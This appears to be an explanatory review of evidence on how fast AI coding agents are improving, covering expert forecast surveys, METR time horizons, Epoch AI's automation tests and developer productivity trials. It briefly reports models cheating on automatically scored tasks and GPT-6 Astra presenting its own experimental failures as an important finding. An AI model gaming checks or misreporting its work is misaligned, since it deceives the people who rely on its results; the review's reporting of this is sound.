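These well-known engineers are not a representative sample of the profession. They are well known partly because they write often and have strong views, and readers share posts about a dramatic change of mind more than posts about an ordinary week. If 5% of engineers thought AI would replace programmers within three years, and they posted about AI ten times as often as everyone else, they would write about a third of the posts on the subject. Anyone who used those posts to estimate how many engineers hold this view would get a number nearly seven times too high.

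Prominent engineers also tend to work in unusual conditions. Many can choose their own projects, start new codebases and decide how much risk to accept. An engineer who maintains a bank's twenty-year-old payment system can do none of these things, and may have seen much less of what agents can do, or many more of their mistakes. The statements are still a useful record of what skilled people noticed and when, but not of how common these opinions are.

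### How wording moved researchers' dates

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI conferences about when AI will match human workers. It asked some of them when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when to expect "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

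In the 2023 survey, the predicted dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation were 69 years apart. The dates should be close together, since an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation.

| What AI must be able to do | 10% chance by (2023) | 50% chance by (2023) | 50% chance by (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
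| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

This survey supports both the claim that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 and the claim that they don't expect AI to be able to do everyone's job until the next century. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of a general ability, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons, judges and plumbers, and of what could go wrong in each job. Whatever the reason, many of the researchers can't have had a settled date in mind before they were asked.

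In one year, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the one for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys may have caused much of this shift. Both surveys are now out of date because they predate the everyday use of coding agents.

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, a researcher gives the year by which there is, say, a 50% chance of human-level AI. In the "fixed-years" version, the researcher gives the chance that it will exist by a certain year. Answers to the fixed-years version tend to imply later dates, although someone with firm beliefs would give matching answers to both.

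A poll of engineers would face all of these problems. An engineer who is asked when AI will be able to do every task in their job may think of the bug that an agent fixed that morning. If the question is when software engineering will be fully automated, the same engineer may think of the meeting in which three departments couldn't agree on what the software was for. If engineers are anything like AI researchers, the median answers to the two questions could be decades apart, and headlines might report only one of them.

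Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, looked back at a group of people who had forecast AI progress in 2025, whom it loosely described as junior AI professionals. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years before the median of the 2023 researchers, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters also gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI notes that such views are fairly common among people who work on AI safety. A poll of engineers recruited through an AI newsletter could easily be skewed in the same direction.

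### Newer forecasts from experts, Hassabis and Legg

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 is much more recent, but it isn't a survey of engineers either. Its panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, provided it arrives this century. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 2047. Even this survey defines AGI a little loosely. In the main text of the institute's article, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, but in a footnote it must outperform "the top human performance", which is a higher standard.

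The same panel predicted when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, with an 80% success rate. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Both groups expected this about twenty years before AGI. An engineer could similarly expect agents to be able to do their job soon and AGI to arrive around mid-century, without contradicting themselves.

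The panel may be underestimating how quickly AI will improve at software tasks. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that AI could complete at that success rate took people about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already most of the increase expected for the year. This is some reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel did, though not a strong one, because the panel's definition of AGI also requires doing the work of lawyers, managers and every other mainly non-physical occupation.

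Experts raised their expectations only slightly as coding agents spread. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Many of them must have heard about coding agents, and perhaps used them, without much changing their view of AI's long-term importance.

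Demis Hassabis's forecast moved faster. His June 2026 forecast worked out to mid-2029 to mid-2031, and his October one to about October 2028 to October 2029. The early end moved earlier by roughly eight months and the late end by roughly twenty.

Shane Legg's forecast of even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 differs from the expert panel's forecast of 2050 partly because they define AGI differently. Minimal AGI only has to do what most people typically can, while the panel's AGI must beat nine in ten professionals at a limited cost. Definitions don't explain why Hassabis's forecast is about twenty years earlier than the panel's, because a system with all the abilities his definition requires would probably meet the panel's standard too, unless it was very expensive to run. Hassabis and the median expert seem to disagree about how fast AI will improve.

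One reason to take the earlier date seriously is that Hassabis has seen unreleased models and research results that most of the panel have not. He also leads a company that benefits if investors and recruits believe AGI is close. Karpathy's date of about 2035 falls between the two, but he gave it before agents changed how he works. If he thinks those agents have brought continual learning closer, his date should have moved, though he could reasonably have kept it if they are only better at writing code.

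## Tests of how long a task agents can finish

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how quickly coding agents are improving, is usually given as the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. A model with a 27-hour horizon would still fail about half of its attempts at tasks of that length, which is more than three working days for an engineer. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, and a program scores them, so nobody has to decide whether the result is good enough to use.

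### From timed tasks to a single number

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would make it two and a half.

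METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model in a harness that lets it use tools. The model gets six separate attempts at each task, with limits on time and the amount of text. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating, such as code that passes the automatic scoring without solving the problem.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. Using the logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to 16. The curve can be written as:

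P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the standard logistic one, 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))), simplified to remove the logarithms. When t equals h, t / h is 1, so the chance of success is one half for any β.

On the forum LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a β of about 0.81, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete roughly a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours.

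The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times reflect someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. An engineer who has maintained the code for years might need 20 minutes for a task that took METR's contractors two hours. For that engineer, an agent with a two-hour horizon replaces much less than two hours of work.

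### From one hour to 27 hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon in that paper, about 50 minutes. The table uses METR's later estimates where they exist, which are based on a larger set of tasks that METR adopted in January 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
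| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's original figure for Opus 4.5, discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), was slightly lower, at 4 hours 50 minutes.

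From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth has since been faster, and Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The rate is slower when calculated from the first and last figures. The horizon grew from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to about 47 hours.

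These rates are compatible because the one-hour figure comes from the old tasks and the 27-hour figure from the new ones. If the 3.6-month trend had held on the new tasks since March 2025, the best model of that month would have had a horizon of about 34 minutes on them. A fitted trend also accounts for the models in between, which the calculation from endpoints ignores.

Mixing the two sets of tasks can produce much stranger results. The increase from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to the 27-hour figure in November is only 1.2 doublings in nine months, or about one every eight months. This calculation is very weak evidence that progress has stalled, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain and the model might not get 12 hours on the new tasks.

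In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228, which substantially changed its estimates for the same models (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates rose for newer models and fell for older ones, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

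METR needs new tasks because models keep becoming too capable for the old ones to measure. In May 2026 it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, although it occasionally misread detailed instructions.

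Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has found these figures hard to predict. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. When Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours weeks later, Cotra wrote that the software forecasts already looked much too conservative. The November result of up to 27 hours is close to the January forecast, though that forecast was for a score on METR's older tasks.

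### How uncertain a horizon is

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours, about the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5, to 66 hours, more than eight working days. Cotra says it is so wide because the test had few very long tasks and the model succeeded at most of the tasks, so there were few failures to show where its limit was. METR also had to guess how long many of the long tasks take, because it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set.

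When there are few tasks of a given length, a handful of them can move the whole fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. That result alone would suggest a horizon above an hour, but the estimate was 59 minutes because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the curve down for shorter tasks too.

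The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The January figures in the table may therefore be a little too high. For OpenAI's o3, published estimates include 92, 94 and 121 minutes, and the revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives about 110. These differences would matter little to an engineer deciding whether to use the model, but they make rankings of models with similar scores unreliable.

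*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis published in late November, focuses on how long people took to finish the tasks. METR leaves out people who failed a task, which makes some tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for those failures raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. People also differ in speed, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon would then be about five hours or about 28 hours instead of 12.

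The doubling time was much more stable, moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not test what would happen if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and the growth rate would be wrong too.

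Even an accurate doubling time does not show that AI is improving at a steady pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a statistical model to 26 AIs and 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. An AI could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a small improvement, but needed a much larger one for the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, so the rapid growth up to early 2025 included some easy doublings. The doublings since then have been harder, which makes the recent pace more impressive than a chart of horizons suggests.

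### Reliability at 80% and 99%

Few engineers would give a three-day job to a colleague who had a 50% chance of failing. The way agents fail determines how much shorter a task must be for them to finish it reliably.

The simplest assumption is that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. Suppose it has a 27-hour horizon, meaning it finishes tasks that take more than three days' work half the time. Its chance of failure is then 2.5% per hour, and its chance of completing a task of t hours is 0.5^(t / 27). It would have an 80% chance of completing a task of 27 × log(0.8) / log(0.5), or about 8.7 hours, and a 99% chance of completing one of about 23 minutes.

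GPT-5's results suggest that even assuming a constant chance of failure is too optimistic. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, which would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes under that assumption, but the measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The next table applies both patterns to a 27-hour horizon.

| Chance of success | Constant chance of failure | GPT-5's curve, scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
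| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The last column assumes that newer models' success falls off in the same way as GPT-5's, which may not be true. The 99% row is especially doubtful. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99%, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If one task in 50 had a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

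GPT-5 does worse on short tasks than the constant-failure model predicts because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for it. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have given the same result six times in a row. GPT-5 may therefore fail a short task that includes something it can't do, yet finish a longer one that doesn't.

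Running the agent again won't help much with a task it always fails. But an engineer who learns to recognise the tasks it always completes can hand over two-hour jobs and expect far more than half to succeed. The horizon is an average over METR's tasks, so an engineer may do better or worse than it depending on which tasks they choose.

METR's 80% time horizons have also grown quickly. The Mythos preview's was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, more than seven times GPT-5's nine months earlier, though the two were measured on different sets of tasks. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day, which suggests that the preview's 50% horizon was at least that long. If the chance of failure were constant throughout a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours, so the preview probably fell short of that pattern too.

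*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives much lower figures, based on data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI on their own staff's work. Its central estimates are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam compares these with an extrapolation of METR's trend that puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one.

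The comparison exaggerates the gap between METR's results and the companies' data. The 26.7 hours is somebody's projection from other benchmark scores, and METR reported about that length in November at 50% success, not 80%. Based on the table above, the matching 80% horizon would be about five to nine hours, which is still 25 to 45 times the OpenAI estimate. Some of the remaining gap may come from requests that nobody could have carried out, an objection Naam lists. If one in five requests at a company is impossible or too vague to complete, even a perfect agent can complete at most 80% of them, however short the tasks are.

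### Work that a program can't score

Horizons also vary widely by subject. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. In the same note, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours for software. Even within software, task length isn't always a good guide to difficulty. Longer jobs presumably tend to pay more, but on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test built from freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't correlate with whether a model could do it.

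AI is so good at code partly because code is easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, a computer can run a program's tests millions of times and reward every attempt that passes. It cannot so easily judge whether a research idea was worth pursuing, especially if the answer takes months to emerge. Automatically scored benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to check, so their results may be a poor guide to how well AI can do the rest of an engineer's job.

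METR's November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives these ratings but also reports that METR's staff did not consider any AI-written design useful. That seems to conflict with a rating above the bar, unless a design could meet METR's minimum standard without being one the staff would want to use. METR's own rating is the better guide, and it shows clear improvement from a low starting point.

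In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from what METR (2026) calls a conceptual reasoning dataset, which it had included among its five tasks for Opus 5.5 in September. The dataset includes ratings that METR can compare with a model's scores. This is a more limited test than designing an evaluation, because the model has to recognise a good argument but not produce one. Still, it is closer than debugging to some of senior engineers' work, such as deciding which of two proposals rests on a mistaken assumption.

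Kinniment and colleagues found that the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, which a program can score. The models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but it is difficult to measure how fast. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. Two experts may disagree about whether a design is good, and METR can't run hundreds of attempts if a researcher has to read every one.

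METR has found similar weaknesses when testing individual models. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and focused on the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably carry out leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) called Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, but only on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication, though METR approved the final text.

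### Epoch AI's own work as a test

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on tasks from five areas of Epoch AI's staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find relevant information and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch AI scored the results against a checklist of what it expects from its staff, where 100% means it would be willing to hand the task over to a model.

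The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected their work or sent it back for changes on every task. The models may be meeting the easier requirements and missing the ones that take up most of a person's time, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the task is 65% automated. Hong and colleagues found, for example, that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

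One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why such work needs checking. While running a small experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the code ran and the report had a clear conclusion would have accepted the work, but a person who knew the subject would probably have been suspicious of so many empty answers.

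The agents did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's charts, but still produced one too crowded to read easily. An engineer who spends the day writing software could therefore get much better results from agents than a colleague who decides what the software should do.

Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The organisation now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps the test useful for comparing models, but the average score then doesn't measure how much of Epoch AI's work AI can do. If the organisation kept removing such tasks, the score could stay at 65% for years while the staff handed one task after another to AI.

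In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. None of the six models tested met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The result shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and still need someone to correct its work. However, it applies to one small research organisation, and Epoch AI both wrote the requirements and judged the answers. A company with lower standards for its charts might already find the models' work acceptable.

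Older models did much worse on complete freelance projects. A reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues cites results from the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 real projects from 23 fields. GPT-5 automated 1.7% of them and the best agent 2.5%. Nearly half of the failures were work below a professional standard, and over a third were incomplete or unusable files. METR estimated GPT-5's software horizon at more than two hours at the time. Most of the projects were not software, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a software horizon can be a very poor predictor of success in other kinds of work. Models have improved a great deal since, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current ones would score.

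### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

Even in ordinary programming, code that passes its tests may not be ready to merge, because tests rarely show whether it will be easy to change later. Suppose an agent fixes the astropy bug by copying 40 lines from another file and changing two of them. All the tests pass, but a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, might still refuse the change because anyone who later corrects the original 40 lines would also have to remember the copy.

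METR says that agents do substantially worse when a person judges the whole piece of work than when a program scores it. In a study from August 2025, its researchers gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the changes they reviewed was ready to merge. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and code that didn't follow the project's conventions. The researchers estimated that it would take 20 to 30 minutes to get a change that passed the tests ready to merge, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

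That study used few tasks and a model that is now old. In a larger METR study, published in March 2026, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes that AI agents wrote to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the SWE-bench test. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. If an agent scored 70% on the benchmark, a maintainer might therefore accept its work on only about 35% of the problems.

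Some of those refusals reflect the maintainers' strictness or inconsistency as well as the quality of the code. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one, and would have rejected about a third of them. The researchers adjusted for this when they calculated that half of the passing AI changes would be rejected, because otherwise the agents would have looked worse than they were.

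The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and sends in a corrected version. An engineer who uses an agent at work can give it comments too, and may have a version worth merging a few minutes later. But somebody first has to read the code, notice the copied lines and explain what is wrong with them. Time horizons and benchmark scores don't include the time this takes.

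## Trials of whether the tools make engineers faster

An agent can write a change in five minutes and still slow an engineer down, if explaining the job, reading the code and correcting it take longer than writing it by hand. Randomised trials can measure this because they assign the tool to tasks or people at random. No published trial seems to show how much the agents of late 2026 speed up professional engineers. In the best-known trial, the tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, so many developers avoided working without AI that the organisation does not trust the result.

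### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 developers between February and June 2025. The developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. The researchers paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because the developers described each task before the toss, they could not make the AI tasks smaller afterwards.

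If the toss allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers sent their finished code through the project's normal review, then reported how long they had worked, including time spent on reviewers' comments. They also recorded their screens so the researchers could check who had used AI and how.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning specialists.

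The developers misjudged the difference AI would make, but their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6 both with AI and without it.

The 19% figure is adjusted for task difficulty. Before the adjustment, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but forecasts made before the random assignment suggest that those tasks were slightly harder. With only 246 tasks, random assignment can leave such differences, and the small sample also explains why the interval is so wide.

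### Why AI slowed these developers down

The developers could choose not to use the AI, so being allowed to use it should have slowed them down only if they often used it where it didn't help. In the recordings the researchers examined, developers used AI in about five out of six tasks where it was allowed. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' over-optimism about how much the AI would help.

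The other four explanations concern the code and the models. The developers knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add, and they slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large, with 1.1 million lines of code on average. The models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The models also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why a project avoids a method that looks simpler. Becker and colleagues warn that this part of their analysis is speculative, because they had too little data to test 21 explanations separately.

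METR's time horizons also suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have failed most of the trial's tasks if it had worked alone. Its time horizon was about an hour, while the tasks took two hours on average, even for people who knew the code thoroughly.

Some simpler explanations for the slowdown don't fit the data well. The researchers found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. Most developers used much the same editor with and without AI, and those developers were still 24% slower when they used AI. Developers also didn't clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, though an engineer with a year's practice might have done better.

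It is less clear why the developers felt faster. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter. In the recordings, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible. Waiting for the AI took only 4% of their time.

When AI was allowed, the developers also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast a task would take. Because tasks took 19% longer with AI, that is roughly a quarter more lines per hour worked. A manager who counted lines would have concluded that AI was making these developers more productive, which is a reason to be cautious about companies' own activity records.

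The result covers a narrow kind of work. Developers had to split any job they expected to take more than two hours, so the trial did not test handing over a job that lasts days. Becker and colleagues say their finding is compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also expected more reliable models to help even these developers. The trial measured the slowdown with tools from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then.

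### Earlier trials that found gains

Most earlier trials had found that AI helped. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a review of how AI is changing software engineering, cites a laboratory experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote a very basic web server in JavaScript 55.8% faster. Developers could see the tests their code had to pass. Becker and colleagues point out that the model had probably learned from a lot of similar code, an advantage it would have in few real jobs.

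*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google that used a harder task. The researchers gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex job, some with three AI features and some without. They estimated that AI cut the time spent on the task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval.

The largest trials took place at Microsoft, Accenture and a third big company, with 4,867 developers in all. *From Determinism to Delegation* reports that developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and that less experienced developers gained most. The assistant was the 2022–2023 version of GitHub Copilot, which mainly completed lines of code. *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* (Thomas, 2026), a German team leader's review of the evidence, gives the estimate's standard error as 10.3 percentage points, so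 the true increase could easily be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

The researchers in those companies counted pull requests, but developers decide how much work goes into each one. Someone who used to send a feature and its tests together could start sending them separately and appear to have doubled their output. METR's design rules this out by defining the tasks in advance, but it tested a different group, people with five years' experience of the same code. If beginners gain the most from AI, these developers would probably gain the least. The results could all be right for the people and tools they covered.

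### Repeating the trial with newer tools

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025. By then many open-source developers were using terminal agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 joined, bringing more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Some projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Pay had fallen to $50 an hour.

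| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means tasks took less time with AI. AI seems to have slowed the returning developers down in the first trial and saved them time in the second, but the range for each group in the second trial includes zero. The six who did not return may also have differed from the ten who did. METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before. It bases this mostly on conversations with them, and calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

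The main problem is which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even if they were paid and chose the tasks themselves. Among those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, although such tasks would show a large gain from using AI.

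For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them. All ten would take 20 hours without AI and 16 with it, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds two of those four from the trial, the remaining eight take 16 hours without AI and 14 with it, so the measured saving is only 12.5%. In the scenario in the table's last column, AI also makes the other six tasks 10% slower.

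| Tasks withheld | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving | Saving if AI slows the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 | 20% | 14% |
| Two of the four | 16 | 14 | 12.5% | 5% |
| All four | 12 | 12 | 0% | −10% |

In the last case, a tool that saves this developer 14% of the working week appears to slow them down by 10%. A trial can also understate the savings when some developers refuse to take part. If three developers each save 10% and a fourth saves 60%, the average saving is 22.5%, but the measured average falls to 10% if the fourth refuses.

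For these reasons, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. This assumes that the developers correctly judged which tasks AI would speed up, and those in the first trial had misjudged this. But the newer agents were better, and a developer who expects to save 18 hours can greatly overestimate the savings and still save a good deal of time. The lower pay also makes the refusals harder to interpret. Some developers who turned down $50 an hour might have accepted $150, so their refusals may not show how much they relied on AI.

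Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task takes. Suppose an engineer spends 10 minutes giving instructions to an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and reviews its code for 10 minutes. The task took 20 minutes or an hour, depending on whether the wait counts. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, the measured time saving could be either two-thirds or zero.

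Other developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers give up on the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they do finish make working without AI look faster than it is. Some also said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI, so the work was not always equally good in the two groups of tasks.

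### Choosing people by chance instead of tasks

As an alternative, METR has considered assigning each developer at random to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, since they could lose AI for the entire trial.

Anthropic's economists avoided that problem in a trial of social scientists by recruiting only people who had not yet adopted coding agents. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 7 December 2026) reports that the company gave 400 randomly chosen researchers two months of Claude Code, starting in March 2026. After six months they had started 14% more data-based projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

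Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to extra papers. The two groups also differed less in their use of AI than one would expect from the design. For data cleaning, 34% of those with free access used AI, compared with 25% of the control group. For analysis, the shares were 42% and 35%. A trial like this measures the effect of offering people an agent, which can be much smaller than the effect of using one every day.

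Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had taken up agents on their own. They produced more research than those who hadn't, and an automated grader rated their work higher. Productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools, so without the trial, these results could have been mistaken for evidence that agents help researchers produce more papers.

The approach would be hard to copy with software engineers because most already use agents, and those who don't are unlikely to be typical of the profession.

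### Speed and value

Surveys are cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. Only 87 were software engineers. The others included 129 academics and PhD students, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded.

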